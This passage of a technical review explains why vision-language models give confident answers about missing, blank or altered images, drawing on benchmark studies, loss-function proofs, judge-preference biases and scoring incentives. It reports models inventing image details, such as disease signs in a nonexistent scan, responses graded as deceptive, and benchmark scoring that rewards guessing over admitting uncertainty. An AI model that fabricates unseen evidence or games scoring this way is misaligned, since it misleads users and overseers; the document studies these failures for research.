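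The tests differed in other ways too. OpenAI's 9% is for GPT-5 with reasoning, whereas the Stanford team also tested the GPT models with reasoning switched off. Phantom-0 has many kinds of images, while CharXiv has only charts. OpenAI counted responses that a grader classified as deceptive, while the Stanford team counted every response that showed no uncertainty and didn't mention the missing image. Neither team changed these factors one at a time, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

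OpenAI's later results show that the improvement was fragile. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which covers GPT-5.2, repeats the CharXiv test and separates prompts with strict rules about answer format from those with lenient rules. The table shows how often each model attempted an answer.

| Rules for the answer | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
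| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

OpenAI attributes the increase partly to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to point out that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 gave more weight to following the format. Format instructions can't explain the whole increase, because GPT-5.2's rate also rose by 20 percentage points under the lenient rules. Over the same two versions, OpenAI's estimate of deception in everyday ChatGPT use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so the missing-image result did not reflect a general decline in honesty.

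The form of the answer affects other models' mirage rates too. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly raised its mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 44.7% to 89.9%.

### How much a model loses by ignoring the image

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* explains mathematically why training permits mirages. The argument starts with ordinary training examples, which include the image.

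Let *V* be the image, *Q* the question and *A* the correct answer. The training loss is the average of −log p(*A* | *Q*, *V*), which is large when the model gave the correct answer a low probability. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A correct answer has a loss of one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and two bits if the probability was 1/4.

Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain the answer is. H(*A* | *Q*) is the average uncertainty that remains when only the question is available, and H(*A* | *Q*, *V*) is what remains with both the question and the image. The paper calls the difference text-sufficiency:

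I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

This is how much information the image adds about the answer. The name can be confusing, because a value near zero means the text is almost enough on its own.

The paper's first proposition is that the best possible model that ignores the image has a loss exactly I(*A*; *V* | *Q*) higher than the best possible model that uses it. The proof assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities.

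1. Let *c* stand for the information that a model uses. Given *c*, the correct answer is *a* with probability p(a | c), and the model gives that answer a probability of r(a). Its average loss is

−Σ p(a | c) log r(a) = −Σ p(a | c) log p(a | c) + Σ p(a | c) log [p(a | c) / r(a)].

The first sum on the right, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the answer, and the model cannot change it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if r matches p. The lowest possible loss is therefore the entropy, and the model reaches it by giving every answer its true probability.

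2. A model that uses the image has *c* = (*Q*, *V*). Its lowest average loss is H(*A* | *Q*, *V*).

3. A model that ignores the image gives the same probabilities whatever the image shows, so for this model *c* = *Q*. Its lowest average loss is H(*A* | *Q*).

4. Subtracting the first loss from the second gives H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*), which is I(*A*; *V* | *Q*).

Suppose the question is "Does this bird have two legs?" and the answer is yes for 99% of the photographs in the training data. If every photograph settles the question, H(*A* | *Q*, *V*) is zero, and the cost of ignoring the image is

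0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 = 0.08 bits.

If the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes for 90% of the photographs, looking at the photograph provides at most 0.47 bits of information about the answer on average, and if it is yes for half of them, at most one bit. An unclear photograph provides less because it leaves some uncertainty. The limit can be higher for questions with more possible answers. If one answer is correct for 99% of the photographs and the remaining 1% are spread evenly over 100 other answers, the limit is 0.15 bits, compared with 0.08 if there is only one other answer.

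Most of the 0.08 bits comes from the one photograph in a hundred where the answer is no. A model that ignores the image gives "no" a probability of 1%, which produces a loss of 6.6 bits on that photograph and almost none on the other 99. Training therefore penalises the model for ignoring the image, but only on rare examples. If the training data contain no unusual birds, there is no penalty.

The proposition shows that a low loss does not prove that a model uses the image. As the paper acknowledges, it does not show that training produces models that ignore the image. Whenever the image adds information, a model that uses it can reach a lower loss. The paper suggests that training may still favour the text, because the language model already predicts text well when it first receives images. Good predictions from the text leave a smaller error for the visual part of the model to learn from.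 The proof does not cover this hypothesis.

How often models can answer from text alone also varies widely between real datasets. The paper's researchers gave five commercial and open models 4,751 questions from ten areas, with and without images. At least one model answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions. This is weak evidence that the text was enough, because the figure for multiple-choice questions was 61.0%, below the 69.9% expected from five models guessing at random. A more useful result is that adding the images raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points in one area but by 77.3 in another. A model that ignored the images as a shortcut would lose little accuracy in the first area and a lot in the second.

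### Why the model fills in a likely image

The first proposition covers only questions that come with the right image, and the second addresses what happens when there is no image. The loss is an average over the training examples, so if none of them has a missing or mismatched image, the loss does not depend on how the model responds in those cases. Two models that behave identically on the training data therefore have the same loss, even if one abstains when the image is missing and the other describes an invented one.

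A model still has to produce some probabilities when the image is missing. The paper proposes that they are

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ p(a | q, v*)

Here p̂(v | q) is how likely the image *v* is to accompany the question *q*, based on patterns in the training data, and *v*\* is the most likely image. The integral averages the model's answers over all possible images, weighted by each image's likelihood. If one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, the average is close to the answer for that image. A model asked to check a photograph of the retina for diabetic eye disease would then give the answer that suits a typical photograph sent with such a request. In the Stanford study, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to such a request by describing small haemorrhages and yellowish deposits.

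The paper proves that the training loss does not depend on how a model responds when an image is missing. The formula assumes that the model then averages over the images that its training data make likely. The final approximation also requires one image to be far more likely than the others. Gemini 3 Pro gave a range of diagnoses over its 200 runs, which fits an average over many images better than a single most likely image.

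If the assumption holds, it could explain why the invented scans tended to show disease. The paper argues that images enter training collections because they show something noteworthy, so a scan that accompanies a medical question is most likely to be abnormal. Outside researchers can't check this directly because Google has not published Gemini's training data. The wording of the request is another possible cause.

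It is also hard to tell from the answers whether a model fills in an image at all. If p̂(v | q) matches how often each image really accompanies the question, the average over images is exactly p(a | q), the same as for the best model that ignores images. A model that represents a likely image internally would then give the same answers as one that only uses word statistics. GPT-5.1 scored lower when asked to guess, which hints that something more than word statistics is involved, but Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't identify the mechanism.

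One experiment supports the idea that ordinary training leaves this behaviour unchecked. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained further on questions with the correct images only, its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. It never abstained when the image was blank. However, most of the target answers were only a word or so long, so the model may have learned to answer briefly and directly, which is known to increase mirages. The paper's training method, TIDE, adds blank and wrong images for which the correct response is to decline to answer.

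### Does the language prior also win when the image is present?

*Mirage Probes* (2026) checks whether a model uses an image by comparing its answers with and without the image. Another way to check is to change the picture so that the usual answer becomes wrong. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) did this with familiar things, for example by adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They made the images with image generators and code, and people rejected any generated images that were poor or debatable.

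The researchers tested five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) with neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered images. The table shows their average accuracy on the test images.

| Subject | Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% |
| Car and shoe logos | Different number of stripes, circles or other parts | 6.13% |
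| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
| Optical illusions | Originals, and versions with the opposite answer | 50.87% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% |

The overall average was 17.05%. The optical illusions have only two possible answers, so the models did about as well on them as random guessing would. Without them, the average is 11.4%.

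Low accuracy could mean that the models are bad at counting, so Vo and colleagues recorded how often an answer matched the one that would be right for the ordinary version of the subject, such as two legs for a chicken. This happened 75.70% of the time. On yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models were right on all the original images but on only 25.11% of the altered ones. Some of the images are hard, since people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark, but the models did much worse.

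The image encoder doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, at least for counting legs. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of VLMs' image encoders, and it identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, so the information was available before the language model wrote its answer. This result is weaker evidence about the five models in the table, because their makers don't release their encoders.

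Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the share of expected answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. The researchers suggest that the background helps a model recognise a familiar subject, which makes the familiar answer more likely. Writing the subject's name on the image, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by two to six points.

The model still uses the image when it makes these errors, because it has to identify the animal to answer "two" for a chicken and "four" for a puma. It then gives the usual number of legs for that animal, even though the picture shows a different number. The first proposition suggests why training would permit this. Almost every chicken in the training data has two legs, so once the model has recognised a chicken, counting its legs hardly lowers the loss.

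A regular pattern within an image can apparently mislead a model in much the same way as a well-known fact. The researchers made up the patterned grids, so the models couldn't have learned the right numbers in advance. Even so, 43.45% of the answers matched what the surrounding cells would suggest.

Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the image helped very little, and showing them examples of altered animals didn't help. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on some of the questions, but even longer reasoning lowered it. Tools for cropping and zooming raised o4-mini's accuracy by only two points, partly because it used them on just 29.66% of the questions.

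The effect of model size differed between the two kinds of test. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* found that the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45.0% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model to 28.1% for the 72-billion-parameter one. Vo and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral families tended to do worse on altered objects than smaller ones, and gave the expected answer about 1.26 times as often. Larger models may be better at detecting blank images but also have stronger learned associations, such as between chickens and two legs.

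GPT-5 and Grok 4, released later in 2025, made similar errors on the altered images. The newer models that Luo and colleagues tested in October 2026 still have the same weakness when an object lacks a part it normally has.

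## Why does training favour a full answer over a short one or a refusal?

Text-sufficiency explains why ordinary training allows answers that ignore the image, but not why models so often give a full answer instead of refusing. Researchers have blamed four other parts of training: instruction data whose questions nearly all have answers, captions that include details the model can't see, judges that rate informative answers higher, and grading that gives no credit for abstaining. The best experiments are on captions, though they don't involve refusals. The argument about grading rests on simple arithmetic, but it is less clear how much grading has shaped the VLMs people use.

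### Questions that assume their object exists

A language model wrote the questions, answers and long descriptions in LLaVA's instruction data, using existing captions and other annotations without seeing the photographs. A question based on a caption about a bicycle will normally be about that bicycle. Training on such data therefore gives a VLM many examples of naming a bicycle's colour and very few of replying that there is no bicycle.

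When a picture can't settle a question, the training data may still supply an answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces several such answers from the LLaVA dataset. A man standing next to his luggage "might be discussing his travel plans", and a boy may be wearing an oversized shirt to play dress-up. These answers list possibilities instead of saying that the photograph doesn't show the reason. The paper uses them to illustrate speculative language, so they don't show how common it is in the data.

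Later datasets reuse questions from LLaVA's instruction data. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) lists five public datasets for preference training. Three take their questions from LLaVA's data, and a fourth takes some of its questions from there. Preference training on these datasets therefore gives a model few new chances to learn that a question can be wrong.

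LRV-Instruction, a dataset from 2023, was an early attempt at a remedy. GPT-4 wrote its instructions, some ordinary and some negative. The negative ones mention an object that isn't in the image or get a detail of a real object wrong, and the paired answers point out the mistake. The LRV-Instruction paper reported that two VLMs of the time hallucinated less after training on the dataset. This shows that negative examples can help, but not that their absence caused the original problem.

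In *Describe, Don't Ask* (November 2026), Shen, He and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training several versions of Qwen3.5-9B on the same 6,241 image regions. Each version learned to match the predictions of a copy of itself that had a clearer view. Most practised on questions that a much larger VLM had written, each about an object present in the region. One practised instead on eleven fixed requests that didn't name any particular object, such as describing the region or transcribing its text.

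The researchers then asked about a bicycle when the picture showed a scooter, about a real dog when it showed a figurine, and about oranges when it showed strawberries. Three question-trained versions described the absent object, while the caption-trained version described the one shown and rejected the question. The caption-trained version also had the highest average on eight tests of fine visual detail (71.6, against 69.5 for the best question-trained version), so weaker visual perception doesn't explain its caution.

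One of the question-trained versions used the same loss function as the caption-trained one, so the loss probably doesn't explain the difference. But the caption-trained version was also trained on a wider range of tasks, and Shen and colleagues give examples of false premises instead of rates. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* found that mirages increased after training only on correct images, which supports the same explanation, though the short target answers may have contributed. The evidence for this cause is suggestive, but no experiment here isolates it.

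### Captions that go on too long

A model also learns when to stop from its instruction data. Yue and colleagues note that LLaVA's detailed descriptions combine information from several annotators or specialised vision models, so they can include small details the VLM can't perceive. A VLM that learns to match their length and detail has to write about things it can't see. During instruction tuning, the probability LLaVA assigned to the end-of-sequence token fell, even at the points where the training text ended.

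The loss function explains why this can happen. Suppose the training caption continues with the token *y*, to which the model gives a probability of p(y), and that the model gives the end token a probability of p_end. The loss at this position is −log p(y), which splits into two parts:

−log p(y) = −log [p(y) / (1 − p_end)] − log(1 − p_end)

The first part measures how well the model predicts the next token, assuming that the caption continues. The second part penalises the model for the probability it gave to stopping, p_end, so the pressure to continue is strongest where p_end was highest. In the middle of a sentence, p_end might be 1%, which adds only 0.01 to the loss (using natural logarithms). But suppose the model has described everything it can detect in the image, and p_end is 60%. If the training caption then mentions a tiny clock on the far wall, the penalty is 0.92.

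Yue and colleagues leave the end token out of the loss calculation wherever the training caption continues, so the model isn't penalised for giving that token some probability. Where the caption ends, they keep the ordinary loss, which trains the model to stop.

This helps only if a model's readiness to stop reflects what it can see. One test measured how strongly each part of the input influenced LLaVA-1.5 7B's predictions on 500 detailed descriptions. For an ordinary word near the end, the current sentence mattered about as much as all the earlier sentences together. For the end token, the earlier sentences mattered far more, which suggests that the model considers the whole description when it stops.

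The team then changed the input without changing the number of tokens. Covering the image with noise made the model more likely to stop. Attaching a second, unrelated picture or hiding the first 30 tokens of the description made it less likely to stop. All three results fit a model that compares the text it has generated with the visual input. If the model had only learned a typical caption length, these changes should have made little difference.

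This is compatible with the MoHoBench result that noise generally made models refuse less often. A model can run out of details to describe in a noisy picture without mentioning the noise.

Yue and colleagues trained four models for one more round with the changed loss, then tested their captions on 500 COCO photographs. They trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on the full LLaVA instruction set and the other three on its 23,000 detailed descriptions. Recall here means the share of objects in the photographs that the captions mention.

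| Model | Average caption length | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 100.6 → 76.2 | 50.0% → 36.8% | 15.4% → 11.3% | 77.1% → 74.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 100.9 → 85.1 | 47.2% → 36.8% | 13.0% → 11.4% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
| LLaVA 7B | 57.8 → 39.9 | 35.4% → 27.0% | 13.8% → 13.2% | 64.8% → 57.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 7B | 87.2 → 62.2 | 38.0% → 27.0% | 11.1% → 9.8% | 66.3% → 66.6% |

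Shorter captions have fewer chances to include an invented object, so a lower CHAIR-S is unsurprising. CHAIR-I is more informative because it measures the share of mentioned objects that are invented. It fell by about a quarter for LLaVA-1.5 7B, so that model's captions became more accurate as well as shorter. For the original LLaVA, CHAIR-I barely changed and recall fell by almost eight points, which suggests that most of its improvement came from shorter captions.

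Further training with the ordinary loss left LLaVA-1.5 7B's hallucination rate roughly unchanged, so the extra training alone can't explain the improvement. Cutting captions short or raising the end token's score during generation either removed fewer hallucinated objects or lost more real ones than the changed loss did. However, nothing in the changed loss directly lowers the probability of stopping, and hallucinations kept falling throughout the training round, so a general drift towards short captions may explain part of the effect.

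A second experiment kept the ordinary loss and changed the data. To score each training example, the researchers added up the penalties for giving probability to the end token before the text ended, −log(1 − p_end), and subtracted the loss on the end token where the text did end. A high score means the example mostly discourages stopping. They then repeated the original LLaVA's instruction tuning from the start, each time leaving out a different fifth of the examples.

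| Examples left out | Average length of training text | Average length of model's captions | CHAIR-S | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178.3 | 57.8 | 35.4% | 64.8% |
| Random 20% | 178.2 | 68.9 | 35.5% | 61.9% |
| 20% with the highest scores | 168.2 | 45.5 | 27.0% | 58.9% |
| 20% with the lowest scores | 176.8 | 100.6 | 46.6% | 68.6% |

Removing the lowest-scoring examples produced captions more than twice as long as removing the highest-scoring ones, although the length of the training text hardly changed. The effect apparently depends on whether the training text continues past the point where the model would have stopped. The results are somewhat noisy, however. Removing a random fifth lengthened the captions by 11, and removing the highest-scoring 30% reduced hallucinations less than removing the highest-scoring 20%.

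This is the best-supported of the four causes, because two different interventions on the end token had the predicted effect. But Yue and colleagues tested only image descriptions, using models from 2023. Their explanation also covers only how long an answer continues, not whether the model should have answered at all. A model that answers "brown" to a question about a dog that isn't in the image stops after one word, but that word is still a hallucination. Telling a model to answer directly can even increase mirages, so models trained to write less still need to be taught to abstain.

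### What judges reward

Preference training could teach models to abstain if judges preferred honest refusals to invented answers. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same question *x*, with a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻. It starts with a fixed copy of the model, π_ref, and trains the model π to lower this loss:

−log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log (π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] )

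The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the constant β. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than the fixed copy does. The formula has no separate term for accuracy, so the model can learn anything that tends to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, including their length and tone.

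Researchers have studied these side effects most closely in text models. Older reward models, the networks that score answers during preference training, often gave long answers higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and two versions of the correct answer, which averaged 171 and 477 words. An older reward model scored the long version higher, but several newer ones penalised length and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias towards length, and apparently overcorrected.

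The bias against uncertainty was more consistent. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding that opening to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

VLMs tend to favour longer options when they answer multiple-choice questions. According to *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), accuracy fell by 2% to 38% when the correct option was shorter than the others and rose by 1% to 70% when it was longer. Blurring the images strengthened this bias. These results concern how VLMs choose answers, so they don't show that the judges used to train VLMs also favour longer answers.

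The most direct evidence about VLM judges concerns informativeness, which is the amount of explanation, context or detail an answer adds to a minimal reply. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the name of a park, which can't be answered from the image. One answer was that the name isn't visible, and the other was an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. People preferred the first answer, but the VLM judge chose the second. When asked the question directly, the same VLM correctly replied that the name wasn't visible in the image.

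To measure this bias, the team took pairs of answers that people had already compared and had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without the image. They compared how often each judge agreed with people when people preferred the more informative answer and when they preferred the less informative one. On one benchmark, the gap between the two agreement rates was 59.0 percentage points for GPT-4o, 52.9 for Llama-3.2-90B-Vision and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

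People preferred the less informative answer in 32% of the pairs, and GPT-4o agreed with people on 66% of all pairs. It must therefore have agreed about 85% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer, but only 26% of the time when they didn't. Random choices would agree half the time, so the 26% shows a bias towards informative answers, not just difficulty with those pairs. GPT-4o's role in deciding which answers were informative could have inflated its measured bias, but the other judges had the same bias.

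When Zou and colleagues made the answers equally long, the gap shrank to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, 40.2 for Llama and 33.7 for Gemini. Length therefore explains only part of the bias. Removing the images lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people by one point, so it was judging mostly from the text.

Favouring informative answers is different from favouring confident ones, and a November 2026 result suggests that some judges rate hedged wording higher. Liang and colleagues examined VLFeedback, a preference dataset in which GPT-4V rated answers from 12 VLMs. They kept only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 15%. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones, and 1.85 times as many phrases like "appears to be". After DPO on GPT-4V's ratings, LLaVA-1.5 7B used 2.3 times as many hedges as before.

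To test more recent judges, the team added hedges, an opening such as "Based on the visual information in the image", and a sentence of filler to 96 answers from LLaVA-1.5 7B, without changing what the answers claimed about the image. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all gave the rewritten answers higher average scores than the originals, by 0.17 to 0.20 points. Each judge also flagged slightly fewer of the rewritten answers as hallucinated, but the difference was only one to three answers. Because the team made all the changes together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hedging.

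These results seem to conflict with those of Fein and colleagues, possibly because the two teams studied different kinds of hedge. "I'm not entirely sure" signals that the whole answer may be wrong. "Suggesting that they are on holiday" adds a guess to a description, making the answer more informative as well as more hedged. VLM judges might therefore reward informativeness and hedging without rewarding abstention. This explanation is speculative, because one study used text-only reward models and the other used general-purpose VLMs as judges.

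A preference for hedged wording doesn't necessarily make answers more honest. In the text models that *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge was only a weak sign of error. It would be an even weaker sign if a model learned to add "appears to be" more often whether or not it was sure.

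The effects of preference training also depend heavily on how the answers in each pair differ. In 2024, Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.6 7B with DPO on several datasets. The table shows the model's scores on POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects and on LLaVABench-in-the-Wild, a test of open-ended answers. The last column shows the share of known objects that the model's captions mentioned.

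| Training data | How the pairs were made | POPE | Open-ended answers | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.4 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
| VLFeedback, 80,000 examples | GPT-4V ranked answers from 12 VLMs | 81.8 | 90.6 | 66.7% |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 examples | Same | 86.3 | 83.1 | 68.0% |
| RLHF-V, 5,700 examples | People corrected errors in answers | 83.9 | 70.6 | 64.3% |
| POVID, 17,000 examples | GPT-4V inserted errors into good answers | 88.1 | 78.1 | 73.5% |
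| Altered VLFeedback, 5,000 examples | GPT-4 inserted errors into preferred answers | 87.5 | 88.6 | 70.1% |

Training on the full VLFeedback set made open-ended answers score much higher but lowered the POPE score by 4.6 points, as one would expect if GPT-4V's rankings reward something other than accuracy about the image. Training on the altered version, in which the rejected answer was a copy of the preferred one with errors added, improved both scores, so preference training doesn't have to trade accuracy for more appealing answers. The POPE scores are imprecise. When the team checked 100 supposed errors, they found that up to 20 had wrong or debatable labels.

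Reward models can also learn shortcuts from pairs of answers that differ in accuracy. Amirloo and colleagues trained one on the POVID dataset that identified the preferred answer in 99% of new POVID pairs but only 24% of RLHF-V pairs. Another, trained on RLHF-V, was right on 86% of RLHF-V pairs and 12% of POVID pairs. The edited answer is the worse one in POVID but the better one in RLHF-V. The researchers suspect that the reward models learned to tell original answers from edited ones, which would explain why they did worse than chance on the other dataset.

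Training on judges' preferences doesn't always increase hallucination. When Liang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on GPT-4V's ratings, the share of COCO captions with an invented object fell from 60.8% to 52.0%. For InternVL3-8B, a newer model, it rose from 34.4% to 38.0%. The evidence that judges favour informative answers is strong, but neither Liang's nor Amirloo's team measured whether preference training made models abstain less.

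### Grading that gives nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students in an exam. A student who gets one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank should always guess. The researchers argue that most benchmarks are graded this way, so developers who try to raise their scores produce models that guess. If two models know the same things but only one guesses when unsure, that one will rank higher.

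In their account, errors begin in pretraining. A model that fits its training text well will still make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but grading discourages that. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

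A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes giving one point for a correct answer, zero for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. Let *c* be the number of points that an error costs, and *p* the probability that the model's answer is correct. The expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p − c(1 − p).

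Abstaining scores zero, so the model should answer only if p − c(1 − p) > 0. Adding *c* to both sides gives p(1 + c) > c, and therefore

p > c / (1 + c).

With no penalty, *c* and the threshold are both 0, so any chance of being right justifies an answer. A penalty of three points raises the threshold to 3/4. The table shows the expected score for answering under each scheme. The first row is a random guess at the day and month on a milk carton whose date is out of view.

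| Chance of being right | No penalty (c = 0) | Penalty of three points (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | +0.003 | −2.99 |
| 25% | +0.25 | −2.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.90 | +0.60 |

The incentive is especially strong for VLMs because they can often guess correctly from the question alone. In the Stanford study by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images. Ordinary grading gives it 43.8 points per hundred questions for these answers and none for saying that the images are missing. If each wrong answer lost three points, the same answers would score about −125. Answering every question would score worse than abstaining on all of them only if the penalty exceeded about 0.78 points per wrong answer.

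Benchmarks can also include unanswerable questions and give a point for recognising them. If *q* is the probability that a question is unanswerable, abstaining has an expected score of *q*. When errors aren't penalised, answering has an expected score of *p*, the probability that the answer is correct, so the model should abstain whenever *q* is larger than *p*. TUBench and MoHoBench already contain such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few special tests aren't enough while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, and they want those benchmarks to change their scoring.

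The arithmetic shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but it doesn't show that benchmarks have made real models behave this way. Vempala describes the work as entirely theoretical, and it deals with language models in general. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

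OpenAI's missing-image results are the closest thing to a test of the theory on VLMs. GPT-5 did better than o3 after training that rewarded admitting failure, which fits the theory, but the two models also differed in other ways. GPT-5.2 later did worse, which shows that other pressures can undo the effect.

Changing the penalty helps only if the model estimates *p* reasonably well. A model that wrongly assigns a 90% probability to its guess at a date it can't see would still answer if the penalty for a wrong answer were three points.

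## Do models register that a question cannot be answered?

A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to abstain only if its calculations contain some information about whether the question can be answered from the image. A model that reports a number from an unreadable sign may lack that information, and would need better vision or more examples of missing evidence. Or it may have the information and answer anyway, in which case the way it chooses its answer would have to change. Several 2026 studies found such information inside models that still answered. Whether the models use it, and whether it covers every kind of missing evidence, is less certain.

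### The VAD-R study

He and Chen asked models questions about images, also asked whether each image answered the question, and compared the two responses. Their benchmark, VAD-R (Visual Answerability Diagnosis with Rationales), uses unedited photographs and has 1,852 questions, half of them unanswerable.

A large VLM wrote candidate questions about counts, attributes, locations and text, and 30,386 remained after a first quality check. The wording of some questions gave away whether they were answerable, so the researchers trained a small classifier to predict this from the question alone. They kept the 8,357 questions that were hardest for the classifier, roughly a third of the total. Another VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, checked the 4,066 supposedly unanswerable ones against the photographs, and only 926 passed. The researchers then added an equal number of answerable questions. A human expert checked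 100 of the test questions and confirmed 93 of the annotations.

Each unanswerable question has at least one label for what is missing, and some have several.

| Gap in the evidence | Questions | Share of the 926 |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant part is too small or lacks detail | 485 | 52% |
| Something hides it, or it is not visible | 410 | 44% |
| It lies outside the frame | 106 | 11% |
| The text is unreadable | 103 | 11% |
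| The object is absent | 88 | 10% |
| The answer needs outside knowledge | 16 | 2% |

He and Chen tested 11 models on 300 of the questions, in two modes. In direct mode, a model received only the photograph and the question. In judgement mode, the prompt began with "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" and required a yes or no.

| Model | Unanswerable: abstained in direct mode | Unanswerable: said no in judgement mode | Answerable: said yes in judgement mode |
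|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 11.4% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Three closed models, average | 16.3% | 94.9% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |

The models identified far more unanswerable questions in judgement mode than in direct mode, but they also rejected many answerable ones. In direct mode, the open models attempted every answerable question and the closed models attempted 98.0% of them. In judgement mode, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 98.7% of the unanswerable questions but also 61.6% of the answerable ones, which is weak evidence that it could distinguish between them. GPT-5.4 mini rejected 89.4% of the unanswerable questions and only 9.9% of the answerable ones, which is much better evidence.

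A model could produce both sets of results from the same information if it required much stronger evidence of a gap before abstaining in direct mode. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL-3B has an internal score for how doubtful a question is, and the scores for answerable and unanswerable questions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Its yes-or-no answers then imply that the centres of the curves are about 1.36 standard deviations apart. A threshold high enough to flag only 13.3% of the unanswerable questions would flag about 0.7% of the answerable ones, or one in 150, and in direct mode the model abstained on none of the 150. This calculation shows that a model could rarely abstain even if its internal score separated the two kinds of question fairly well, but it doesn't prove that such a score exists.

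The difference between the modes may be smaller on questions that a VLM hasn't already screened. Qwen3.6-27B had rejected more than three-quarters of the supposedly unanswerable questions, leaving only those that it could confirm were unanswerable. Its score of 96.7% on them in judgement mode is therefore unsurprising.

The difference also varied by question type. GPT-5.4 mini answered "no" for every unanswerable counting question in judgement mode but abstained on only 1.6% of them in direct mode. The Qwen models abstained on 67% to 71% of unanswerable location questions even in direct mode.

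A model can correctly call a question unanswerable without identifying what is missing. One question asked for the number on a distant billboard that was too blurred to read. When He and Chen told Qwen2.5-VL-3B to judge the evidence before answering, it called the question unanswerable, but the reason it gave was that the image provided no information about a billboard.

### Is the explicit question a hint?

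Asking whether a viewer can reliably answer a question hints that there may be a problem. If the hint only made models reject more questions, they would reject answerable and unanswerable ones alike, as Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly did.

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested a milder hint on 16 models. It used a physics simulator to make 1,404 pairs of cases, each with an answerable version and a version that a single change made undecidable. In 202 pairs, the change was a wall that hid the outcome. In 500, the video stopped too early, for example before a die had settled. The other 702 kept the full video but changed the question, for example to ask about a ball of a colour that never appeared.

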